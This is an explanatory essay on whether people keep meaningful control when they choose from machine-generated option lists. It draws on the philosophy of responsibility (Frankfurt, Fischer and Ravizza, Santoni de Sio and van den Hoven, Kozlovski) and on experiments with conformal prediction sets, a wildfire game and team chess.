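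Suppose a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already on the list. A list with only a one-week holiday and a list with only a four-week holiday give equal freedom. If we add a three-week holiday to both, the first list gives more freedom, because three is further from one than from four. Adding a two-week holiday to both then keeps that order, because two is equally far from the nearest option on each list. One, two and three weeks therefore give more freedom than two, three and four. But if we add two weeks before three, the same reasoning gives the opposite result. Van Hees found a similar contradiction when he measured the distance to the furthest option instead. A varied list may still be more useful than a repetitive one, but a designer can't simply infer how much freedom it gives from how varied it is.

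### When every option is wrong

Some decisions require a person to be able to reject the whole list. Suppose software gives a military operator three targets and all three are unlawful. Someone in control of an attack must be able to stop it if it is unlawful. If the operator has to choose one of the three, she can't stop it, so she doesn't have the control the situation demands, and adding a fourth unlawful target wouldn't give it to her.

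The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, has proposed five levels of human supervisory control over weapons:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
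5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

A machine-made list belongs on level 2, which Sharkey accepts only if the person choosing deliberates properly. That person must be able to judge whether an attack is necessary and appropriate, whether any listed target is permissible, and which target could probably be attacked with the least harm to civilians. They therefore need enough time and few enough distractions to notice that a target is illegitimate. Sharkey is especially wary of ranked lists because a person in a hurry will tend to accept the target at the top.

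The word "any" excludes a forced choice, because judging every target impermissible is pointless if the operator must attack one anyway. She could still walk away from the console, but she would then be defying the system rather than using control it gave her. (Whether people can be responsible for an act when they had no alternative is a separate question.) A choice that lets her reject every target passes this part of the test but may fail the rest, for example if she has only eight seconds to decide and can't see what surrounds the targets.

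Software that removes unlawful targets before anyone sees the list would help, but whether an attack is lawful can depend on events after the software compiles the list. If a school bus stops beside a fuel depot, an attack that looked permissible a minute earlier may no longer be permissible. The operator's judgement is useful because the filter can be wrong or out of date, but a system designed as if the filter were perfect leaves no role for that judgement.

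Every available action may also be bad, whatever the list contains. A doctor with ten patients and four ventilators faces a terrible choice with or without a computer, and a list of terrible options would describe her situation accurately. The operator's case is usually different because she could refrain from attacking. If her list omits that option, she lacks an acceptable one because of the system's design, not her circumstances.

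### Menus drawn up by people

Leaders have long chosen from options that other people prepared. An article in E-International Relations (2022) describes how planners in the US Army and Marine Corps identify "decision points", the moments in an operation when they expect the commander to make an important decision. Because the commander may have to act quickly, the planners usually list specific courses of action (complete candidate plans) for each point in advance. They use what is essentially a spreadsheet to record the events that should trigger a decision.

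If we think a commander who chooses among her staff's three plans is in control, it seems unfair to say that one who chooses among a machine's three plans is not. This is a good reply to the claim that a short list always removes control. But it shows only that a machine's list need not be worse than a human one, and human lists can be bad. In one version of Jill's story, she becomes a teacher after society has removed engineering and most other occupations from her options because it considers them unsuitable for women. Foster calls this agenda manipulation and regards her choice as compromised, although it was people who limited her options.

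People also need some kind of menu, because they can't examine every option. At one plan per second, the care home's manager would need more than thirty million billion years to see every plan her program can represent. If control required people to consider every alternative, nobody would ever have controlled a serious decision. But the need for some filter doesn't make a particular filter a good one.

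Filtering can increase a person's control by leaving her more time to examine the options she might want. This depends on whose standards the filter applies and whether they suit the case. On most days, the manager may welcome a rule that removes plans separating residents from their carers. But if the gas will reach the home in 45 minutes, she needs a way to turn off the rule, because it hides every plan that gets the residents out in time.

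The E-International Relations article warns that a commander may already have lost control before choosing. It treats a decision as the output of a process and compares that process to a recipe, in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the meal. The comparison also applies to human staff, so the difference a machine makes must come from how it changes the process.

A commander can question a staff officer about a list of options more fully than she can question a conventional planning program. If she asks why there is no northern route, the officer might explain that the road is mined, or he might admit that he never considered it and then work out a plan. The program can answer only the questions its designers anticipated, although a language model will respond to almost any question. A staff officer may also realise that the commander has asked the wrong question. And he can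 be held responsible for an omission, while responsibility for a program's omission may be spread among people who have never met the commander.

Other differences favour the machine. It can produce a new list in seconds if the commander changes a limit, and it can keep a record of every plan it discarded, whereas a staff officer who dislikes a plan can leave it out without recording it. The agenda-setters in Romer and Rosenthal's model were human officials, such as a school superintendent who might sincerely believe that the community needed to spend more. A program's objective can differ just as much from the commander's, but engineers can inspect it if they have access and it is written as an explicit formula.

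A shared program can also repeat the same omission in many places. A staff officer who overlooks the northern route affects one headquarters, but if a hundred headquarters use the same program, the route may be missing from all their lists. Their commanders then won't discover the omission by comparing lists.

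## Can a person be in control without being able to go outside the list?

Critics of machine-made lists tend to assume that people must be able to go outside the list to be in control. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about a similar assumption, that people are responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it. One influential theory of meaningful human control grew out of the work of philosophers who reject the second assumption.

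### Acting without an alternative

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle of alternate possibilities, which holds that a person is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines a man, Jones, who decides for his own reasons to do something and is then threatened with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he acts on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though the threat would have moved him if he had decided otherwise.

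A critic could reply that Jones might still have defied the threat, so Frankfurt changes the story. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide differently, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain to make him decide and do what Black wants. Jones decides for his own reasons to perform the act, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but excusing him seems unreasonable because Black made no difference to what Jones did or why. Frankfurt adds that a machine could be programmed to do what Black does.

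He concludes that lacking an alternative excuses people only when that lack is the sole reason they acted as they did. Suppose the lander's commander must choose among sites A, B and C, and she has studied B for a year and would choose it from a map of the whole Moon. The lack of a fourth option doesn't explain why she landed at B, so it gives her no excuse if the landing goes wrong. If she wanted the hidden shelf and took B only because she couldn't enter the shelf as a landing site, she can fairly point to the limits of the list.

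She has three options, while Jones had one, which makes it easier to hold her responsible. But the option generator always acts, whereas Black never does, and she might never have thought of B if it hadn't appeared on the screen. Frankfurt's argument therefore fits a commander who has already made up her mind better than one who forms her preference from the display, and people often use decision aids because they haven't made up their minds.

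### Guidance control and regulative control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built a theory of responsibility on cases like Frankfurt's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) recounts their example of Sally, who is driving a car with dual controls. She steers right, and her instructor lets her. If she had shown any sign of going another way, he would have used his own controls to turn the car right. Sally lacks *regulative control*, which requires alternatives, but she still has *guidance control* because her own steering turns the car. Fischer and Ravizza argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility.

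Guidance control has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the act must be moderately reasons-responsive, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. An agoraphobic may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so his process fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and hypnosis. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin for the outcome.

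Now suppose mission control tells the commander that the ground at B is loose, and she switches to A. Her choice responds to reasons. If the ground is loose at all three sites, she may recognise the reason to avoid them all but be unable to act on it. Whether she still has guidance control depends on whether we count the process as her deliberation alone, which works well, or as her deliberation combined with the display, which can't respond to that reason.

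### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the technology as part of the process. Their theory of meaningful human control turns Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into requirements for people and machines together.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know a fact only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how a system can give the right answer without tracking what matters, using the example of software that told wolves from huskies in photographs. The software gave good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

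*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires the person at the screen to be able to go outside the list. Two possible programs for the care home illustrate this. The first shows the manager three plans and accepts no others, but it first has her enter what matters most to her and takes a reading from a river gauge. If she wants to keep residents with their carers, it lists the 47-minute plan first, and if the river rises, its plans use the hill road instead of the bridge. The second program shows two hundred plans, all of which cross the bridge, and its list doesn't change with her priorities or the river's height. The first program tracks two of her reasons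 even though she can't go outside its three plans, while the second tracks neither.

A list that contains the right option today may still fail the test. A program that always shows one plan for each road would include the hill road during a flood, but only by luck, and it would still offer the two flooded roads. To test whether a program tracks a reason, someone has to change the reason and see whether the list changes.

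The test is also much harder to pass in a forced choice. In an open choice the manager can make up for what the program misses. If she hears that the river is rising, she can take the hill road even if it isn't on the list, so she and the program together respond to the flood. In a forced choice she can't, so the option generator has to respond to every reason that might make the whole list wrong. The theory allows forced choices but makes them hard to justify in unpredictable situations. Designers can ease the problem by simplifying the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, for example, giving driverless cars their own lanes if the cars can't deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians.

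The theory leaves a larger gap on whether the chooser has control. It requires a system to track human reasons, but not necessarily the chooser's. The reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers may be enough. The landing could then meet both conditions because of the engineers who set the slope limit, while the commander has little control of her own.

Wood objects that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. The thermostat in his example tracks no moral reasons. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold for him, the thermostat won't respond to his condition, but Wood would say that its owner controls it and has forgotten an obligation. One possible reply is that the owner is part of the system and can respond by turning up the heat. Wood thinks the owner would have control even if he could set the temperature only in the early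 morning. But the owner could still choose any temperature then, whereas someone who agrees in advance to use a forced list may have no idea which options it will leave out.

### When reasons leave the choice open

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the relevant reasons often don't favour one action, even after a system has weighed them. Tracking seems to rest on the assumption that they will. He uses "reasons underdetermination" for cases in which the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the options are equally good. Ties don't count, because people can settle them by picking at random.

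His example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be absurd to say that they have exactly the same value. A common test is to improve one option slightly. If the two careers were exactly equal, paying the lawyer another pound a year would make law the better choice, but it doesn't. The care home's manager may be in the same position when choosing between a 40-minute plan that separates twelve residents from their carers and a 47-minute plan that separates none. If she can't say which is better, saving ten seconds on the bridge probably won't help her decide.

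The lack of a unit for measuring such things is only part of the difficulty. Kozlovski points out that justice has no unit either, but a policy that rejects immigrants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

Philosophers disagree about why some options are hard to rank, and therefore about how to choose between them. Some think the criterion is vague. "Better for the residents", for example, may have several legitimate meanings, and choosing one of them (precisification) makes a ranking possible. Ruth Chang thinks instead that options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. On her view, a person can then commit to one option, and the commitment gives that person a new reason to choose it.

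Kozlovski finds that none of three proposals for achieving tracking deals with the problem. One has systems track only good reasons, rather than whatever motivates the user. Another sets explicit moral limits on what a system may do or consider. But good reasons within sensible limits can still leave a choice open. The third, from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, places reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence the system's behaviour, and uses rules to settle conflicts between them. If the scale gave every reason a number, it would always produce an answer, but perhaps only by assuming a common unit that doesn't exist. Kozlovski describes an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages or poor conditions. In deciding whether to negotiate or punish them, the officer has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds the idea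 of software calculating a "best" response absurd. Some responses would surely be worse than others, but his argument requires only that two or more be defensible.

His argument also reveals a weakness in using tracking to judge lists, although he doesn't discuss it. Suppose a careers program offers a student law, accountancy and banking, but without the program she would have committed herself to the clarinet. If the clarinet is no better than law, the list may fit the balance of her reasons even though it leaves out the life she would have chosen. We could require the list to include every option that her reasons permit, but then it would rarely be short. Letting her add an option would solve the problem, and that is a form of regulative control.

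Tracing is also difficult. Kozlovski separates accountability (being open to blame), answerability (being able to explain a decision) and attributability (making a decision that reflects one's own values). Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B and cites A's age. The doctor can check that age is an acceptable consideration, which may be enough for accountability. But other factors favour B, so she can't explain why A should come first. If the designers' weights determined the choice, it reflects their values rather than hers. Kozlovski adds that people may hesitate to contest a recommendation when they see that several answers are reasonable.

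He leaves the solution to future research but suggests three directions. Systems could detect these cases and flag them for a person, designers could build in precisification or commitments to settle them, or theorists could look for forms of control that don't centre on reasons. If designers do build in a way to settle them, he thinks the doctor needs clear information about the trade-offs it makes. He also considers having systems make no recommendation when reasons leave the choice open, but warns that this could make them much less useful if such cases are common.

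### Is this the best case for offering several options?

Showing people several options would be a natural way to hand over the cases that a system flags, though Kozlovski doesn't propose it. If the reasons permit three plans, a program that recommends one of them adds a preference that the reasons don't support. Showing all three lets a person make the final choice, which can express her own values, and the result is no worse because no better plan was available.

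This argument would hold even for an excellent machine. The manager who picks the hill road because she knows about the flood contributes something only until an engineer connects the program to a river gauge. But if the reasons don't rank the plans, adding a gauge won't rank them either. Exact ties support the argument much less, because choosing which of two identical minibuses leaves first gives her almost no influence.

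Even so, the program first has to recognise which options are incomparable. It can't do this if it gives each plan a single score, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. A Pareto front comes closer but includes too many plans. Suppose the program finds a new plan that takes 41 minutes and separates nobody. The 40-minute plan that separates twelve residents stays on the front because it is a minute faster, so the list would present the choice as open even though almost anyone would call the new plan better.

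The screen may also not have room for every defensible option. If twenty plans are defensible and only three fit, the software has eliminated seventeen without a good reason.

The person using the aid may not be the right one to make the choice. Chang's idea of commitment suits a student choosing a career, because it is her life, but it is less suited to a doctor choosing between two patients. If the reasons favour neither patient, both might prefer a lottery or a published rule to the doctor's personal commitment.

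Incomparable options are therefore the best argument for leaving the final choice to a person even if machines become very good at everything else. With present software, the ordinary argument that people know things the model leaves out may apply more often. Kozlovski believes reasons underdetermination is widespread but calls for case studies to establish it.

### Responsible but not in control

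Philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's argument. One well-known objection concerns how Black knows what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, something had already fixed what Jones would do, and critics who think this removes responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's defenders have answered with cases that need no such sign, but there is little consensus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even some philosophers who share his aim of reconciling responsibility with determinism reject his argument. Vihvelin, for example, calls it a bad argument in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* (2000).

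This dispute usually matters little for a person choosing from a list, because the list itself contains alternatives. The commander could have chosen A, so she has no excuse for preferring B, even under the older principle. The dispute matters more when every option has the same fault. If an operator had to attack one of three unlawful targets and had no way to refuse, no one can say what she should have done instead. Frankfurt would also excuse her if she attacked only because she couldn't avoid it. But if she would gladly have attacked an unlawful target anyway, Frankfurt's principle allows us to blame her, while the older principle doesn't.

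A more serious objection to the theory of meaningful human control is that a person may be responsible without being in control, which is how Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, read Frankfurt. If so, showing that someone is responsible for picking from a list doesn't show that she controls the decision. Sally may deserve the credit or blame for turning right, but the instructor arguably has more control over where the car goes. Guidance control also doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop an unlawful attack.

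Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely on more than guidance control. They say a person "in the loop" can lack control because they have too few options to influence the process. They also want tracing to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. That seems to require at least one person with some regulative control, though not necessarily the one who picks from the list.

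A person who can't go outside the list may be blamed for options that other people or machines selected. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a philosophical case in which a captain orders a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot. If Jim refuses, all the prisoners will die. On the reading they cite, the captain is responsible because he created the choice. With a machine-made list, there may be nobody in the captain's position, because nobody intended those particular options. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Lists make this easy because a log may record that a commander selected option B but not the thousands of sites that the software had already discarded.

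Naming her as the responsible person doesn't satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so a responsibility gap remains however clearly the rules assign blame.

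But a chooser can share responsibility for a bad list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots should check, or have others check, whether their aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't may be responsible for being "locked in" later. Designers have a matching duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. If the care home's manager skipped a practice drill that would have shown her that her program never suggests staying indoors, she is partly responsible for relying on it during the leak. If neither a drill nor the manual would have revealed the omission, she should answer only for how she chose among the plans she saw.

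## What happens when people may choose only from the machine's list?

The strongest argument for limiting people to the machine's list comes from experiments. When people named the objects in distorted photographs, they got more answers right if they had to choose from a machine's list than if they could also answer outside it. This is surprising, because the option to answer outside the list can't hurt anyone who uses it well. Why it hurt here depends on how the machine built the lists and how often they left out the right answer.

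### Building a list with a known error rate

The lists were prediction sets, which contain the right answer at a stated rate. A common way to build them is *conformal prediction*. It starts from a classifier, a program that gives every possible label a number between 0 and 1. For a blurred photograph it might give "dog" 0.52, "cat" 0.30 and "bear" 0.16. These numbers look like probabilities but are often unreliable, so a designer can't get lists that are right 95 per cent of the time just by adding labels until their numbers total 0.95. Conformal prediction instead tests the classifier on cases with known answers:

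1. The designer chooses an error rate, α. If the lists should contain the right label 95 per cent of the time, α is 0.05. The target rate, 1 − α, is the *coverage*.
2. The designer collects *calibration data*, which are photographs with known labels that the classifier hasn't trained on. Suppose there are 99.
3. The program gives each photograph a score, *s* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the classifier's number for the right label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
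4. The program sorts the *n* scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 95th of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.85. This is the *threshold*.
5. For a new photograph, the program lists every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. Here that means every label to which the classifier gives at least 0.15.

The blurred photograph gets a list of three labels: dog, cat and bear. For a sharp photograph of a truck, the classifier gives "truck" 0.97, so the list has only that label. If no label reaches 0.15, the list is empty, and the designer has to decide what happens next.

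The 95 per cent rate comes from counting. If the new photograph is drawn from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among them all. For 95 of those ranks, the score is within the threshold, so the right label is on the list. The rate holds even for a poor classifier, but the lists will be longer.

### How a list can be wrong and still help

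Suppose a woman has to label 1,000 photographs and would get 800 right by herself. A program gives her a list of possible labels for each photograph, with 95 per cent coverage, and she must choose from the list. About 50 lists will lack the right label, so she will get those photographs wrong. But on the other 950 she might be choosing among three labels instead of sixteen. If she gets 92 per cent of those 950 right, she has 874 correct answers, 74 more than she would have had by herself.

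In general, a forced choice makes her more accurate if

(1 − α) × *r* > *u*

where *r* is how often she picks the right label when it is on the list, and *u* is how often she is right without help. Here she needs *r* to be above 84.2 per cent. The same formula shows who should not use the program. Nobody can get more than 950 right from these lists, so an expert who would get 960 right alone is bound to do worse.

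Lowering α means that fewer lists leave out the right label, which would make a wrong answer certain. But it also makes the lists longer, and people tend to choose less accurately from longer lists. The best α therefore depends on the people as well as the classifier. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) presents a fast way to find it. The method assumes that someone who picks the right label from a list of five would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it. It also assumes that someone who picks a wrong label from a list of five that includes the right one would have been wrong with a longer list too. One answer then shows what would have happened at at least about half of the other values of α. With 120 calibration photographs there are 120 possible values, and about seven answers are enough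 to learn something about all of them.

### The strict and lenient versions

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also compared forced choice with open choice directly. They recruited 2,751 people online, who made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photographs. Each photograph showed something from one of 16 everyday categories, such as chairs, bears and trucks, with enough visual noise to make it hard to recognise. In the strict version, people answered a multiple-choice question that offered only the labels on the list. In the lenient version, the question also had an option called "Other", which let them pick any label that wasn't on the list. (If a list was empty, both versions let people choose from all 16 labels.)

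People working alone were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the classifier's top answer was right 84.8 per cent of the time. At every competitive setting of α, people who could choose only from the list gave more correct answers than people who could also choose outside it.

The likely explanation is that people have few chances to gain by leaving a good list, so they benefit only if they are very good at telling which lists are wrong. Suppose the woman with 1,000 photographs may now go outside the list. When the right label is missing, she notices 60 per cent of the time and then finds it half the time, so she gains 15 correct answers from those 50 photographs. But she would have got 874 others right by staying on the list. If she wrongly leaves it on just 2 per cent of those, she loses 17 or 18 correct answers and ends up worse off.

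Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez support their result by noting that, in the lenient version, people answered wrongly when the right label was on the list more often than they answered correctly when it was missing. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes people who stayed on the list and picked the wrong label, which the strict version wouldn't have prevented. The comparison between the two versions is more convincing. Both used the same kinds of lists, and people did better in the strict version, which had no "Other" option, so that option seems to have lost them more correct answers than it gained.

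The result probably depends on who is choosing. These people were less accurate than the classifier, so when they disagreed with it, they were often wrong. A specialist who knows where the classifier tends to fail might choose an option outside the list less often and with better reason.

### Choosing actions in a wildfire game

Choosing a label means judging what is true, which is different from choosing what to do, as the lander's commander and the care home's manager do. A doctor who must pick a diagnosis from a list may still be free to choose the treatment. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested restricting people to a machine's list of actions, in a task where each action affects the next decision.

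In one experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player put out the fire on one burning tile while the fire on the others could spread. An AI agent that had learned the game scored each burning tile by how useful putting it out would be. The program let the player choose only among tiles that scored close to the best one, and faded the others on the screen. A setting called ε (epsilon) fixed how close a tile's score had to be. At ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 the list shrank to little more than the highest-scoring tile.

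Players who had to choose from the list did best when the setting was quite restrictive, with ε at about 0.1. At that setting, they scored 29.65 per cent higher than players without help. The score is roughly the number of tiles lost to the fire, counted as a negative, so they lost about 30 per cent less forest. They also scored 2.31 per cent higher than the agent playing alone, although the agent was far better than unaided players.

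Most of the 30 per cent gain could have come from handing the game to the agent, so it is weak evidence that human choice adds value. The 2.31 per cent gain suggests that people added something by choosing among the agent's better moves, but it is small and comes from the best of many settings, which tends to overstate a result. The study compared players restricted to the agent's suggestions with unaided players and with the agent alone, but not with players who saw the same suggestions and could ignore them. It therefore can't show whether the restriction or the advice made the difference.

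### When the list is only advice

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether prediction sets help people who are free to ignore them. The researchers registered their plan in advance and gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so the main difference was that prediction sets became shorter when the model was more confident. Psychologists call such tasks "forced-choice" because everyone must give an answer, but participants could pick any label, including ones not on the list.

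In all three tasks, people with prediction sets were more accurate than people without help. They were also more accurate than people who always saw three labels, but by a smaller margin. In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for those with three labels. The lists didn't consistently make people faster, perhaps because reading a list takes time.

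These results show that people can benefit from a list without having to obey it. Even so, participants with prediction sets chose a label from the list 95, 92 and 99 per cent of the time in the three tasks, very close to the coverage rates shown on screen. This might mean that they trusted the lists about the right amount, but it doesn't show that they rejected the lists that lacked the correct label, because someone who ignores 8 per cent of lists at random also matches a coverage of 92 per cent.

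In two of the three tasks, the model alone did better than people who had its help. In the emotion task, its top answer was right 67.2 per cent of the time, eight percentage points above the accuracy of people who saw its prediction sets. If accuracy were the only goal, the best design would have left that task to the model.

### People who would have been right alone

A higher average can hide new mistakes. Suppose that when the woman labels her 1,000 photographs, her results break down like this:

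| | Right label on the list | Right label missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Right without help | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Right in a forced choice | 874 | 0 | 874 |

With the list, she gets 104 more correct answers in the first column and 30 fewer in the second. If these were patients and the labels were diagnoses, 30 people whom a doctor working alone would have diagnosed correctly would get a wrong diagnosis because the program kept the doctor from choosing the right one.

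In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this *counterfactual harm*. It occurs when someone who was right alone would have been wrong with the system. It is difficult to measure because nobody can see the same photograph for the first time both with and without a list. If shortening a list never makes a person miss a right label that is still on it, all the harm comes from lists that leave out the right label, and the woman's total is exactly 30. But no experiment can confirm this assumption for individual people.

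A weaker assumption is that shorter lists don't make people less accurate *on average* when the right label is on them. Experiments can test this, and the photograph study supported it except for very easy images. But the assumption gives only a range for the harm. Without help, the woman gets 180 of the 950 photographs in the first column wrong. Under the weaker assumption, she could also get up to 180 wrong with the list, and these might all be photographs she would have got right alone, so the harm could be anywhere from 30 to 210. She in fact gets only 76 of the 950 wrong with the list, which lowers the upper limit to 106, but we can count those errors only after she has used the system.

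A designer who accepts the stronger assumption can limit the harm before anyone uses the program. The designer collects *n* cases that people have already judged without help and counts the *k* cases in which the person was right but the list would have left out their answer. The designer then lengthens the lists until (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the chosen limit. With 99 cases and a limit of 5 per cent, *k* can be at most four.

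In their tests on the distorted photographs, Straitouri and colleagues found some harm at every setting that removed any labels. Limiting harm to 1 per cent ruled out the settings that made people most accurate. A hospital might accept 30 new mistakes in return for avoiding 104 old ones, but that average doesn't help a patient whose doctor is sure of a diagnosis that isn't on the list. Their measure also counts all mistakes as equally bad and doesn't show whether the harm falls mostly on one group.

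### What a coverage rate leaves out

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, question how well the mathematical guarantee behind these lists fits the needs of the people who use them. Coverage is an average over many cases and can vary greatly between kinds of case. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 photographs were taken in daylight and 100 at night. If the lists contain the right label for 882 of the daylight photographs and 68 of the night ones, overall coverage is exactly 95 per cent. But for someone working the night shift, the right label would be missing from almost a third of the lists. If she had to choose from the list, she could not give the right label in those cases, even if she noticed the problem.

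The promise also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data. If a hospital calibrates its program in summer and a new disease arrives in winter, the lists may be wrong far more often than the stated rate. Hullman and colleagues point out that organisations often keep a person involved because people may adapt to such changes. A forced choice removes much of that benefit, because a doctor who recognises the new disease can't enter it.

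A prediction set also doesn't show which of its labels is most likely, so Hullman and colleagues find no single best way to use one. Some people decide first and then check whether their answer is on the list, while others read the list first and consider only those answers. A very cautious person can follow a clear rule and pick the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the list contains melanoma and psoriasis, referring the patient to a specialist risks a wasted appointment, while prescribing a cream risks leaving a cancer to grow, so the cautious doctor refers the patient. But this rule ignores how likely each diagnosis is, and a doctor who followed it for every rash would refer too many patients.

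Their most important objection is that forced choice seems to make a person either unnecessary or unduly restricted, depending on what she knows. If a doctor has no information beyond what the model has, Hullman and colleagues expect full automation to produce the best decisions, although concerns about liability may rule it out. If she has more, perhaps from talking to the patient, the model's list may be wrong given what she knows. But her extra knowledge might also help her choose between labels on the list. The wildfire players even improved slightly on an agent that could see the same map, presumably because the agent was good but not perfect. Still, the more a person knows that the model doesn't, the more a forced choice is likely to worsen the decision.

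Hullman and colleagues also criticise accuracy as a measure of good decisions. A doctor may be right that a patient's symptoms point to melanoma, but accuracy penalises that sensible judgement if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Accuracy also treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes. A 95 per cent coverage target for lists also weighs mistakes equally, so leaving out melanoma counts no more heavily than leaving out a harmless rash.

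Even by this measure, the benefits of prediction sets over simpler lists are modest. Hullman and colleagues cite an image-labelling experiment in which the largest advantage was 4 percentage points, close to the difference Cresswell and colleagues found in their emotion task.

The experiments on forced choice also cover a narrow range of decisions. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested online volunteers on a single set of photographs, and the wildfire study used what it calls a toy game. The volunteers had no special training, the conditions didn't change, and everyone agreed on what counted as success. These circumstances suit forced choice, but a hospital or a military headquarters may have none of them.

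### Two chess programs and an amateur

Chess provides an older example of forced choice, with a longer record. In 1985 the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer began playing as part of a team called 3-Hirn ("triple brain"), in which two programs each proposed a move and he had to choose one of them. If both proposed the same move, he had to play it.

Althöfer was a decent amateur, rated about 1900. In 1997 a later version of the team, in which the programs offered short lists of moves, played eight games against Artur Yusupov, one of Germany's leading grandmasters, and won 5–3. Yusupov was rated around 2640. By the standard rating formula, Althöfer playing alone could have expected about a tenth of a point from the whole match. Most of the team's strength clearly came from the programs, but Althöfer reported that the team generally played better than either program alone.

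A weaker player could help two programs by choosing between their moves. Suppose each position has one best move, each program finds it 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both find it in 49 per cent of positions, and exactly one finds it in 42 per cent. If the person picks at random when only one is right, the team finds the best move 70 per cent of the time, the same as one program alone. If the person picks correctly two times in three, the team finds it 77 per cent of the time. The person only has to recognise the best move more often than chance when a program suggests it, which doesn't require being able to find it unaided. Programs in the 1990s calculated well but often misjudged long-term plans, so an amateur with some strategic sense could do this.

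Today's engines leave much less room for it. If each program found the best move 98 per cent of the time, the same person would raise the team's rate by less than one percentage point. Even that assumes an amateur can still tell which engine is right, which is doubtful because the best engines are now far stronger than any human player. Top correspondence players, who may use engines and think for days, still choose their own moves, but they draw nearly all their games. Engines misjudge a few kinds of position, such as blocked ones in which neither side can make progress, and an expert can sometimes help there. An amateur who overrules his engine's first choice will usually make no difference or make things worse.

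Whether a person's selection improves the result depends on the gap between the person and the machine, which can change quickly. The wildfire players' 2.31 per cent improvement might disappear with a better agent. If accuracy were the only reason to let people choose, that reason would weaken each time the machine improved.

### Better answers and more control

The photograph experiment shows why accuracy is not a good measure of control. The classifier was more accurate than people working alone, so a program that listed only its top label and required people to tap it would have raised their accuracy by almost nine points while leaving them nothing to decide. Conformal prediction often comes close to this. In the object task that Cresswell and colleagues ran, the average list had only 1.68 labels, and many lists had just one. Their further analysis suggests that prediction sets helped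 people most when they contained a single label, which in a forced choice leaves the person no choice.

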